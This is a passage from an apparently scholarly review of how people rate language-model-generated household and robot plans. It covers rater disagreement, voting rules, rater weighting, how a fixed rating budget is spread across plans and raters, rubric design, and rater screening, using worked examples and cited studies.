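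A confusing plan can mislead every rater, a strict rater will consistently reject more plans, and a tired rater may miss a step they would normally notice. A single round of votes cannot distinguish a rater's lasting tendency from a lapse on a particular plan, so the same raters must judge some of the same plans again.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues did something similar for the two-sentence task in *VariErr NLI* (2024). Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense. They did not endorse about 11% of their own explanations. Removing the labels these supported raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so a good part of the disagreement was error by the annotators' own standards. But each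 pair still had 1.5 different labels on average, so people can continue to disagree even when they stand by their answers after reading everyone else's reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that people disagreed about, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

Plank called this remaining disagreement "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) and argued that researchers should keep it in their data as information. The disagreement comes mainly from people who hold clear but different opinions. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure, but they chose only one in 83% of responses.

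Raters differ partly because some are stricter than others. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, call this "level noise" and measure it as the standard deviation of raters' average answers. It was about 20 percentage points in the 2022 household-plan study. Kejriwal and colleagues found appreciable noise even when Mechanical Turk workers only had to say whether simple statements such as "He drinks milk" were plausible, and they found comparable amounts in a laboratory. Labelling noise changed some estimates of human performance by almost 10% and estimates for ChatGPT by more than 4%.

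One person with an unusual threshold can change a panel's agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators gave identical verdicts on 62% of items. When a new annotator joined for the next round, this fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports alphas from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of one task with the same guidelines, and attributes most of the variation to who was on each team. *CAPE* does not state whether the same five people judged every method, so some of the variation in its kappas may come from differences between panels.

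Raters also have to imagine the situation, so two careful people with the same standard can reach opposite verdicts. Raman and colleagues mention the task "Push all chairs in", which requires no action in VirtualHome because the chairs already start under the table. A rater who pictures a tidy room should accept a plan that does nothing, and one who pictures chairs all over the floor should reject it. The 2022 method failed at another task, "Keep cats inside while door is open", because the door was closed to begin with. Longer training or stricter screening would not settle either case, since neither rater has made a mistake and both would need to know what the room looked like.

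## How votes become a verdict

Researchers combine raters' votes into a verdict in several ways. The simplest is to average the share of "yes" votes over all plans, as Raman and colleagues did and as Huang and colleagues did for their main scores. Other rules give each plan a pass or a fail. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, passed a plan if two of three raters accepted it, while Huang and colleagues, in their separate analysis, required at least 70% of their ten raters to accept it. A more elaborate method estimates each rater's reliability and weights the votes accordingly.

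### Two of three and seven of ten

Call the share of all possible raters who would accept a plan its support, p. Three raters picked at random all accept the plan with probability p³, and exactly two of them accept it with probability 3p²(1 − p). The plan therefore passes a two-of-three rule with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

For a seven-of-ten rule, the chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of seven, eight, nine and ten "yes" votes.

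| Support for the plan | Passes two of three | Passes seven of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 5% |
| 60% | 65% | 38% |
| 70% | 78% | 65% |
| 80% | 90% | 88% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The two rules give nearly the same results for popular plans, but a plan with 60% support will probably pass the first rule and fail the second. A plan that most people would reject still has about a one-in-three chance of passing with three raters.

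The rule can also change which planning method wins. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of approving any plan from method A, while half of method B's plans have a 90% chance and the other half 20%. A has the higher average approval, 60% to 55%. If a plan needs approval from at least two of three raters, A still leads, with 65% of its plans expected to pass against 54% of B's. If it needs at least seven of ten, B leads by 49% to 38%. A strict cut-off favours a method that produces some excellent plans over one whose plans are all passable. Either preference can be reasonable, but researchers should choose the rule before they see the votes.

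Huang and colleagues' human-written plans received 70.05% "yes" votes on average, and 58 of the 88 plans, or 65.91%, passed the 70% cut-off. These two figures don't show how divided the raters were. If every plan had 70% support among potential raters, about 65% of the plans would pass by chance with ten votes each. But the same figures would result if 58 plans received ten "yes" votes each and the other 30 received about one. Another ten raters would pass a noticeably different set of plans in the first case and almost the same set in the second.

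### SayCan's two votes

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan, one of the methods Raman and colleagues later compared, on 101 instructions, such as "Bring me a fruit". They used a one-armed robot in an office kitchen and in a mock copy of that kitchen. Three raters judged whether the plan could achieve the instruction. Three raters also watched a video of the robot and judged whether it had achieved the instruction. Two votes out of three decided each question.

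| Instructions | Mock kitchen: plan / execution | Real kitchen: plan / execution |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions (15) | 100% / 100% | 93% / 87% |
| Abstract nouns, such as "a fruit" (15) | 67% / 47% | 60% / 40% |
| Spelled-out commands (15) | 93% / 87% | 93% / 47% |
| Long tasks (15) | 73% / 47% | 73% / 47% |
| All seven kinds (101) | 84% / 74% | 81% / 60% |

(The real-kitchen results for the seven kinds add up to 80 good plans and 59 good executions, or 79% and 58%, so the published totals are slightly too high.)

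The two votes differ because people voting on the plan ignored whether the robot could physically carry it out. SayCan could choose only from skills the robot already had, so it avoided the unrecognised words that stopped many of GPT-3's free-form plans in VirtualHome. But a skill could still fail, and a longer plan has more chances for failure. If each step works 95% of the time, a ten-step plan works only about 60% of the time. The robot had also learned its skills in the mock kitchen, and moving to the real one lowered the planning score by 3 points and the execution score by 14.

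The gap between plan approval and execution approval was widest when Ahn and colleagues added drawers. Over 21 requests, such as putting a can of Coke away in a drawer, raters approved every plan but only 33% of the executions. Most failures happened because the robot did not open the drawer far enough to put anything in or did not close it completely. Raters could not have foreseen these problems from reading a step such as "open the drawer."

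SayCan did far worse in *CAPE*, where it received about 29% of the votes in VirtualHome and 28% on the robot. The change of rule explains very little of this, because a two-of-three rule would be expected to turn an average of 29% into a pass rate of at most about 33%, no matter how the votes were spread across the plans. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the tasks, the robots' skills, or Raman and colleagues' practice of cutting plans off at the first failed step.

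### When a majority is wiser than one rater

Support measures opinion, and a plan with high support can still fail. Suppose instead that there is a right answer about each plan and that each rater independently finds it with probability q. The majority of three is then right with probability 3q² − 2q³, by the same arithmetic as before. If raters are right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. At 50%, the majority is no more accurate than a single rater, and at 40% it is less accurate, at about 35%.

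Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the majority verdict of independent voters who are each better than chance becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty (summarised in Kohli, 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*).

The theorem fails when most raters overlook a missing step, even if they never talk to each other and are right about most plans. Suppose one plan in five lacks a necessary step, such as opening the fridge. Raters judge the other plans correctly 95% of the time but notice the missing step only 30% of the time. A majority vote will then usually overlook the omission too, even though the raters' average accuracy is 82%, which seems high enough for voting to improve on.

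| Number of raters | Majority correct if every plan is equally hard | Majority correct if one plan in five lacks a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 91% | 84% |
| 9 | 99% | 82% |

In this hypothetical example, nine raters voting together are no more accurate overall than one rater. They almost never misjudge the ordinary plans, but they catch the missing step only 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single rater. Adding still more raters would lower accuracy to 80%, because the group would approve every defective plan. Real raters also overlook missing steps, as the "Go to bed" plan showed.

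Kohli measures the cost of shared mistakes with the same correction that reduced *CAPE*'s 270 votes to about 105, but applies it to the raters' errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r at 0.2, ten raters are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and no panel can be equivalent to more than five. Kohli's study is mainly about language models as judges, but it also estimates that ten people answering questions about short texts are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters. That estimate is probably too high, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth, so a mistake that most people make would not have counted as a mistake.

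### Weighting raters by estimated skill

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They were working on medical records, but their method applies to any set of votes in which the same people judge many of the same items. For yes/no votes on plans, it works as follows:

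1. Give each plan a provisional probability of being good, such as its share of "yes" votes.
2. Treat those probabilities as true, and estimate how often each rater says yes to good plans and how often to bad ones. Estimate the overall share of good plans too.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each plan is good, given who voted for it and who voted against.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change, then accept every plan whose probability is above one half.

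*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through an example of step 3 that is easy to apply to plans. Suppose 20% of plans are good. Ann accepts 75% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, Ben accepts 65% and 30%, and Cal accepts 90% and 20%. Ann and Ben accept a particular plan, and Cal rejects it.

good: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

bad: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

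The probability that the plan is good is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, despite the two-to-one vote in its favour. The probability is low partly because good plans are rare here. If half of all plans were good, it would be 34%, and Cal's vote against the plan would still outweigh the other two.

The method can also handle some kinds of bad raters. Someone who says yes to 90% of plans regardless of quality has no effect on the result, because they are as likely to approve a bad plan as a good one. A very strict rater is still useful, because a "yes" from that person is strong evidence that the plan is good.

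The algorithm has no data on how plans turn out when carried out, so it estimates each rater's reliability from their agreement with the others, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels". If most raters miss the same flaw, the algorithm will lower its estimate of the rater who notices it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal judge ten plans. They all accept four good plans and reject four obviously bad ones. Ann and Ben accept the last two, but Cal rejects them because each lacks a step. The algorithm starts by giving each of these two plans a 67% chance of being good, which rises to 93% after one round and 99.8% after two. Its final estimates are that Ann and Ben make no errors and that Cal wrongly rejects a third of all good plans.

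Kohli tried the method on nine language models whose errors were strongly correlated. It was right 70.7% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority, and 89.5% of the time on another, compared with 88.7%. The remedy is to bring in information from outside the panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which also studied language models as judges, recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes the judges share. For plans, the examples could be plans that a researcher has already run or has deliberately broken by deleting a step.

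### More plans or more raters per plan

A researcher who can pay for 300 votes could collect one vote on each of 300 plans or ten on each of 30. Using more plans gives a better estimate of a method's average share of "yes" votes, because votes on the same plan partly repeat each other, while a new plan also shows how the method does on another task. If half the votes are "yes" and kappa is 0.4, a typical value for *CAPE* in VirtualHome, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points with 300 plans and one vote each, 4.7 with 60 plans and five votes each, and 6.2 with 30 plans and ten votes each.

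Studies of other kinds of rating mostly agree that it is better to spread a fixed number of votes across more items than to collect several votes on each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of translation systems were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that, at all 15 budgets tested, spreading the votes across more items did better than concentrating them, and the difference was significant at 14 of those budgets.

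Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reach a different answer. Their simulations, based on ratings of offensive and toxic posts, suggest that even five to ten responses per item are often too few, and that the best use of a fixed budget is sometimes as many as 100 per item. The answers differ largely because the votes serve different purposes. Homan and colleagues were testing how closely a model's output matched people's responses to each item, so a poor estimate for any item directly affects the comparison. An average over all plans is less sensitive, because errors on individual plans tend to cancel out. A researcher who needs a verdict on each plan, perhaps to decide which ones a robot should try, therefore needs several raters per plan. Measuring agreement also requires several raters per plan, but a sample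 of the plans is enough.

The number of different raters also matters. Raters in the 2022 household-plan study had a 20-point spread in strictness. That spread adds an error of about 6 points to the average if ten people do all the voting, however many plans they read, but only 2 points if a hundred people do it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) likewise found that accounting for raters' habits across items increased the number of ratings needed for a significant result.

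Plans also cost something to produce. If one plan costs as much as c votes, the standard result from survey sampling puts the best number of raters per plan at about

√(c × (1 − kappa) / kappa)

With a kappa of 0.4 and a robot trial that costs as much as 20 votes, this gives five or six raters per plan, so Raman and colleagues' choice of five made sense for the robot. In VirtualHome, where another plan costs very little, they could have spread the same 270 votes per method over all 100 of their tasks, with two or three raters each. That would have cut the standard error for their best method from about 5 points to about 4.

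## What raters are asked and what they are shown

Adding raters makes a score more stable, but they still answer the same question about the same text. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compares labels from people with labels from language models and treats task design as part of the measuring instrument.

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in wording can change people's answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives the example that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts. Whether a plan would work for a particular robot in a particular kitchen is a question of fact, but whether it would "make breakfast" in an unspecified home is partly a matter of opinion.

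### Could it work, or would it work here?

Suppose a rater has to say whether this plan for "Serve a glass of milk" works:

1. Walk to the kitchen
2. Take a glass from the cupboard
3. Open the fridge
4. Take out the milk
5. Pour milk into the glass
6. Carry the glass to the table

Most people would probably say yes. But "Does this plan work?" leaves out where the plan takes place and who carries it out. Here are three stricter versions of the question:

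| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an ordinary home where a person could follow these steps and end up with a glass of milk on the table? | Yes | The cupboard might already be open |
| In this kitchen, the cupboard and the fridge are closed. Would a person who did only what the steps say succeed? | No | Nobody opens the cupboard |
| In this kitchen, the cupboard is open and the fridge is closed. Would a robot with one gripper succeed if it did only what the steps say? | No | The robot is holding the glass when it has to open the fridge |

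Adding "open the cupboard" would change the second verdict to yes, but the third would still be no, because the robot would also have to put the glass down before opening the fridge and put the milk down before picking the glass up again. A model that always wrote plans like this one would score 100% on the first question and 0% on the other two.

The form from the 2022 household-plan study, which uses the phrase "any reasonable scenario", is closest to the first question. It is a sensible test of whether a model knows roughly how people serve milk, but not of whether a robot could use the plan.

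Stricter questions take more work, because a researcher has to describe the kitchen and the robot for each task and raters have to read the descriptions. If the description is complete and precise enough, a plan validator can check the plan instead of paid raters.

### What the rater can see

A rater who sees only the text of a plan has to imagine the circumstances of the person it is for. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of supplying these details. The study used questions that people ask chatbots, including some requests for plans. For a five-day Switzerland itinerary, the added details could include the traveller's budget, favourite activities and companions. Prolific raters made 2,700 choices between two models' answers, some with added details and some without.

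Agreement rose by about 3 to 9 percentage points when raters had the details, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Raters also cited style less often as a reason. But giving the details to the raters alone did not change the winner in any of the three pairs of models. Raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without the details and by 51% to 41% with them. GPT-4o won, by 53% to 33%, only when the models had also received the details before answering.

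Raters who received the details also had to check both answers against each one before choosing, so the increase in agreement may have come partly or entirely from the checklist rather than the details.

For household plans, the most useful detail to show raters might be a list of the available actions and objects. Without one, a rater has no reason to reject "microwave the chocolate milk", which VirtualHome cannot parse. The closest evidence for this comes from the *CAPE* group's workshop paper, in which raters saw truncated plans. The truncation indirectly showed them what the simulator could not do, and it lowered the 2022 method's score.

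Some comparisons of robot plans include an image of the scene. The image can show that a cupboard is closed, but it may not show whether the robot can grip the handle. A video of the robot at work does show this, but raters are then no longer judging the plan alone. The people who watched SayCan's robot were judging the plan, the robot's skill and the luck of one attempt together.

### Yes or no, a score or a ranking

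In *Parsel*, Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022) asked people to rank plans instead of accepting or rejecting them. Parsel is a system in which a language model breaks a task into small functions, writes several versions of each, and searches for a combination that passes a test. For household tasks, the test was whether VirtualHome could execute the resulting plan. The researchers compared Parsel's plans with those from a baseline that followed the 2022 household-plan method, using only baseline plans that were also executable.

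Twenty Prolific participants each ranked the plans for five tasks, for 100 rankings in total. Each task came with three plans in random order, one from the baseline and two from Parsel. One of the Parsel plans also showed the names of its functions, with the steps indented beneath them. Participants ranked the plans by "how accurately they accomplish the task", and placed Parsel's above the baseline's in 69% of comparisons. If the rankings are independent, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

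Participants ranked the three plans but never said whether any of them was accurate, yet the paper's abstract reports that Parsel's plans were more than twice as likely "to be considered accurate". A plan can come first because the other two are worse, and a ranking looks the same whether all three plans work or none does.

In the sample question in the Parsel paper's appendix, "Wash teeth", the baseline plan has 20 steps. It washes the teeth, but then puts the toothbrush in its holder twice and walks to the bedroom. One of the Parsel plans has 12 steps and also gets the teeth brushed, but it includes "plug in sink". A lenient rater could accept both plans and still prefer the shorter one because it is tidier. The instructions made such a preference harder to interpret, because Zelikman and colleagues kept much of the 2022 form. Participants had to decide whether the task could be completed,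 but their answers did not record that decision.

A second survey asked which plans were easiest to understand. Participants preferred the standard Parsel plans to the baseline 63% of the time. With 100 rankings in each survey, the difference between this and the first survey's 69% could easily be due to chance. Parsel's plans may have been both clearer and more accurate, or participants may have treated the two questions as nearly the same. Including a clearly written plan that lacks an essential step would help distinguish these explanations.

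Comparisons do have advantages. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judging paintings agreed more when they compared two paintings than when they scored them one at a time, and the difference was largest for the overall verdict. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which tested both methods on videos of computer-generated gestures, raters were also about six seconds faster per page when comparing pairs than when using a rating scale. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) points out that comparisons can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and that they can depend on which other options are available.

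Scores and comparisons of the same material also often disagree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score a model's answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of them. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs. Most of these were ties in one format but not the other. The winners were opposite in 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs that had a winner in both formats.

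Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between people. If a tie in only one format counts as half an agreement, choices in the two formats agreed 63% of the time. By the same rule, one annotator's choices agreed with the combined choice of three others 62.7% of the time, even though all four used the same format. So the 59% does not show that changing the format changes people's minds that often.

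Asking raters to compare plans is a good way to choose between two planning methods, but it can't show whether the better method is good enough to use. A researcher who wants to know both should first ask raters, yes or no, whether each plan is good enough to use, and then ask which one they prefer.

### One verdict or several

Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023), in *PLASMA*, asked raters for several separate judgements of each plan. They wanted to train small language models on plans written by GPT-3, and needed human judgements to build a filter for the bad ones. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 13,000 pairs of a goal and a plan. The researchers selected 263 workers through a paid qualification round and paid them about $15 an hour.

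The workers rated each plan's topicality (whether it was about the goal), ordering and completeness. They also rated whether the goal was achievable. This keeps a sensible plan from being rated poorly because its goal is impossible. Each question had five possible answers, from "Definitely" to "Not at all".

The researchers then reduced these answers to valid or invalid using a lenient rule. "Somewhat" counted as a yes. A valid plan needed a yes from two of the three workers on completeness, but from only one of the three on each of the other questions. A plan could therefore pass even if two workers said its steps were hardly in order at all. If each worker had an independent 50% chance of saying yes, a plan would pass on completeness 50% of the time and on ordering 87.5% of the time.

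Brahman and colleagues compared finished models by asking workers to score plans from 1 to 5 for coverage of the necessary steps, order and overall quality. The workers scored plans from 16 model setups and plans written by humans. In all 17 cases, the average overall score was within 0.07 points of the coverage score, while the order score was up to half a point higher. The overall question therefore added very little beyond the coverage question. Workers seem to have based the overall score mainly on whether steps were missing, or perhaps they gave similar answers to similar-sounding questions.

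Workers used a different form to rate plans made under an extra condition, such as having no money. They could answer that a plan met the condition, failed to meet it, or addressed it only trivially, for example by adding the step "find money". With a yes/no form, some workers would accept that step and others would reject it, and the researchers would not know why.

Precise criteria may also make it easier for people to agree. Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026), in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, studied plans for answering business questions from call-centre data. Each step uses one of three tools: a database search, a search of call transcripts, or a language model that combines results. Two annotators worked independently from written guidelines, with these results:

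| What was compared | Items | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements on seven separate criteria | 1,680 | 0.82 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Overall ratings on a seven-point scale | 80 | 0.74 | 0.68–0.79 |
| The best plans each annotator wrote | 80 | 0.70 | 0.64–0.76 |
| Error labels for individual steps | 400 | 0.68 | 0.64–0.72 |
| The revised plans each annotator wrote | 160 | 0.66 | 0.60–0.72 |

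Agreement was highest for the separate criteria, moderate for the overall ratings, and lowest for the annotators' revised plans, as measured by similarity. The intervals for the lower four rows overlap, so their order is uncertain. The two annotators were in-house, and people recruited online might agree much less even with the same guidelines.

The rows also measure different things. For the two rows about written plans, a language model scored how similar the annotators' plans were, so a low score can mean that two competent people found different good solutions. Even for the overall rating, annotators counted the steps a plan shared with a reference plan and converted the result into a rating using fixed thresholds. The study therefore does not compare a rubric with free judgement, and provides little evidence of how much a rubric would improve on a question like "Does this plan work?"

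Separate answers also have to be combined. Nathan and colleagues add up points, and only 15 of the 100 depend on whether the plan would answer the query. A plan that did not answer it at all could still score 85, slightly above the best model's average of 84.8. Brahman and colleagues instead reject a plan that fails any one criterion. This makes more sense for a robot, since good ordering can't make up for a step the robot cannot perform.

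The choice between an overall rating and a total of separate scores can change which model ranks first. In the call-centre study, o3-mini had the most plans in the top two categories of the overall rating, almost 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest total on the separate criteria, but at most 30% of its plans were in those top two categories. A language model did the scoring in both cases, so the difference did not come from using different judges.

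### Order, length and the other plans on the page

*Annotation Sensitivity* describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. With both questions on one screen, people found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. In another version, with the questions in a set order, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. The arrangement of questions could also affect how people rate plans. Raters who have just checked whether each step is possible may notice an unopened fridge that they would have missed if the overall question had come first.

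Asking about many criteria at once can also affect the answers, at least when the judge is a language model. Nathan and colleagues gave one model either a single prompt with all seven criteria or a separate prompt for each. The model's ordering of plans by whether they would answer the query matched human judgements 48% of the time with the single prompt and 85% with separate ones. People might cope better with a long form, but they might also get tired.

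Raters may score longer plans higher because they can look more thorough. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in average length between the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. That result may not apply to plans, because the answers were general chatbot responses of limited length, and an extra step in a plan can be necessary or pointless. A researcher could test the effect directly by adding harmless steps to some plans and checking whether their scores rise.

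The other plans a rater sees also affect the ratings, since a mediocre plan may look good after several hopeless ones. Shuffling the plans keeps this from favouring one method over another, but the whole set can still raise or lower everybody's standards. It therefore helps to include some of the same human-written plans in every study.

In Brahman and colleagues' test on the 88 VirtualHome tasks, raters accepted 66.66% of the human plans, close to the 70.05% in the 2022 study. But when the 2022 method was rerun, they accepted only 18.33% of its plans, compared with 66.13% of its translated plans in the original study. Stricter raters would probably have marked down the human plans too, so the drop is more likely to come from the plans. Brahman and colleagues point out that GPT-3's outputs are hard to reproduce. The tasks may also have differed, because 18.33% is 11 out of 60, and no whole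 number out of 88 gives that percentage.

### What a detailed rubric leaves out

A critic could object that detailed rubrics raise agreement by narrowing what they measure. The hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports this, since its detailed guidelines raised agreement by getting annotators to apply a specified belief instead of their own. In the extreme case, if researchers asked only whether a plan has more than five steps, raters would agree almost perfectly, but researchers would not learn whether the plan works.

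Higher agreement does not make a rubric valid. But raters also narrow a vague question, because each has to decide privately what "works" means. One may picture an open cupboard and another a closed one, and the final percentage mixes their answers in unknown proportions. With a rubric, the researcher makes that decision openly, and readers can disagree with it.

A result is misleading when its name is broader than the question raters answered. If raters checked only the order of the steps, the result should be called ordering, not correctness. This matters more for household tasks than for call-centre queries, where the tools are fixed and their functions are well known. A rubric for "make breakfast" might require hot food on the table. Raters would then agree more often, but only because the researcher had excluded cold breakfasts such as cereal.

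Researchers can look for criteria a rubric has missed by ending it with an open question. If a plan passes every item but raters still say it would fail, their reasons may reveal a missing criterion. A stronger test is to carry out some of the plans and check whether rubric scores predict the results better than answers to the vague question do. If they don't, the extra agreement among raters hasn't made their verdicts more useful for choosing which plans to carry out.

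## Who the raters are and how carefully they answer

A plan's score depends partly on who rates it and whether they read it, even when the rating form is carefully worded. Few studies have tested this with plans. Most of the evidence comes from people rating stories, summaries and chatbot answers, and some of it applies to plans better than the rest.

### The same stories on three different days

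For *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a Reddit user, and had GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, and each experiment used new workers. Three English teachers later rated the same material.

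| Raters and what they saw | Relevance: human / GPT-2 | Coherence: human / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story only | 3.46 to 3.71 / 3.44 | 3.92 to 4.11 / 3.82 |
| Workers, both kinds side by side | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.83 / 3.39 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 3.82 / 2.54 | 4.38 / 3.73 |

The ranges in the first row come from running the human-story task on three different days. Average relevance was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third, although the stories and the entry requirements were the same. Agreement about grammar also varied, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, then −0.03, then 0.18. A researcher who ran the task only on the third day would have concluded that GPT-2's stories were as relevant as the human ones.

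Showing the two stories together fixed this, mostly by lowering GPT-2's scores. Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories seem to have got used to them and rated them generously. The teachers told the two kinds apart without seeing them side by side, but not purely because of their expertise. The same three rated both sets, a week apart, so they could compare GPT-2's stories with the human ones they remembered. They also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers rated only one or two.

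The need for comparison probably applies to plans too, since a rater who sees only a weak model's plans has nothing to measure them against. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing human plans into their form. The day-to-day variation is a bigger worry for *CAPE* because its methods may not all have had the same raters. Spreading the work over many raters evens out differences in strictness but gives each rater less time to settle on a standard. A few practice plans at the start would help them do so.

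### Speed and pay

Many of the Mechanical Turk workers in Karpinska and colleagues' study worked too fast to have read the stories they rated. The platform's timer overstated how long they spent, because workers accepted several tasks at once and the timer ran on all of them. Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions instead. One worker averaged 360 seconds per story by the platform's timer, but the median time between their submissions was 13 seconds. Excluding everyone with a median below 40 seconds would have removed 42% of the ratings on average, and 72% in the worst experiment.

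Paying per story rewards workers for rushing. At 20 cents each, someone who spent 52 seconds on a story earned about $14 an hour, and someone who spent 13 seconds earned about $55. Even when the researchers required workers to have a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, 35% of the ratings were too fast, probably because requesters rarely reject anyone's work. Published studies often leave out the details readers need to check for these problems. Of 45 papers that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate generated text, 32 did not report the workers' qualifications and 35 did not report their pay.

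The 40-second limit would be wrong for plans, because an average VirtualHome program is roughly 40 words long and takes about 20 seconds to read. Speed is also a weaker signal of care here, since even a slow reader can overlook a missing step. None of these experiments varied the pay while keeping the task the same, so they do not show whether paying more would make people more careful.

### Screening raters before the work starts

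In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries of documents. They started with 200 people in the United States who already had excellent approval records. Each read definitions and examples, explained the instructions in their own words, and then judged three summaries on six yes/no questions. The last summary contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, and 62 people failed it. Only 26 of the 200 gave answers that matched the researchers' own closely enough to continue. These 26 were offered about an hour of further rating, to test whether they could keep going. Nineteen accepted and 12 finished.

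On a new task, eight of these workers reached an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for workers who had met only the basic entry requirements. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found. When Zhang and colleagues compared a sample of the ratings with expert judgements, the correlation was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65. The selected workers agreed with one another more than the others did, but this interval is too wide to show whether they were right.

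An attention check finds people who are not reading, so it would not catch the raters who accepted "Go to bed" as a plan for going to sleep if they had read it, as they may have. A better screening test would include some plans with a necessary step deleted. Suppose one applicant in five catches 80% of missing steps and the rest catch 17.5%, for an average of 30%. If applicants must reject two broken plans, about 15% will pass, and that group will catch about 70% of missing steps. A majority vote among them would usually find the flaw, which a majority vote among all applicants would usually miss. The test also needs some sound plans, or people could pass by rejecting everything.

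Brahman and colleagues came closest to this with their paid qualification round for plan raters, but they did not report how unscreened workers would have done on the same plans.

### Removing raters afterwards

Researchers can also collect the votes first and discard some raters later. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, had 420 Prolific workers compare pairs of answers that people and a language model had written from search results. Five workers judged each pair on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow. Alpha averaged only 0.19 across the questions. The researchers then ran MACE, a program that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of votes, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. They dropped the judgements of the lowest-scoring workers, about a quarter of the total, while keeping at least three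 judgements for every pair. This raised average alpha to 0.41.

Some of that rise was inevitable, because MACE tends to give lower scores to raters who disagree with the others, and removing them raises agreement whether or not they were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues used MACE with a strict threshold, alpha reached 0.75, but only 7.6% of the workers were left, and they covered 18 of the 30 tasks.

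The 0.41 figure also applies only to comparisons. When workers rated answers one at a time, as people usually do with plans, alpha was 0.21 even after the same correction.

Gienapp and colleagues found no sign of fatigue. Agreement was 0.19 in the first half of a questionnaire and 0.20 in the second. But their questionnaire took 25 minutes on average. A rater in the 2022 household-plan study may have read 264 plans, which would take nearly an hour and a half at 20 seconds each. Agreement would also stay the same if all the raters became more lenient together as they tired.

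### Crowds and experts

People with training often do better than crowds on judgements that need it. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared crowdworkers with three experts on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and the other offered support. The raters answered 21 questions, some much clearer than others. Experts agreed well about whether a reply gave practical advice but poorly about whether it showed understanding. Across the questions, agreement among experts correlated only weakly with agreement between the crowd and the experts (0.17). The correlation was 0.67 for a language model's agreement with the experts.

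A clear question may therefore help only people who take in the instructions, and Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers tend not to read complex guidelines. This matters for detailed plan rubrics like the one in the call-centre study, which used in-house annotators. In *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), 468 Prolific workers judged chatbot replies using much the same material as a model judge. The study included attention checks, but the alpha between one worker and the average of the others was still only 0.32.

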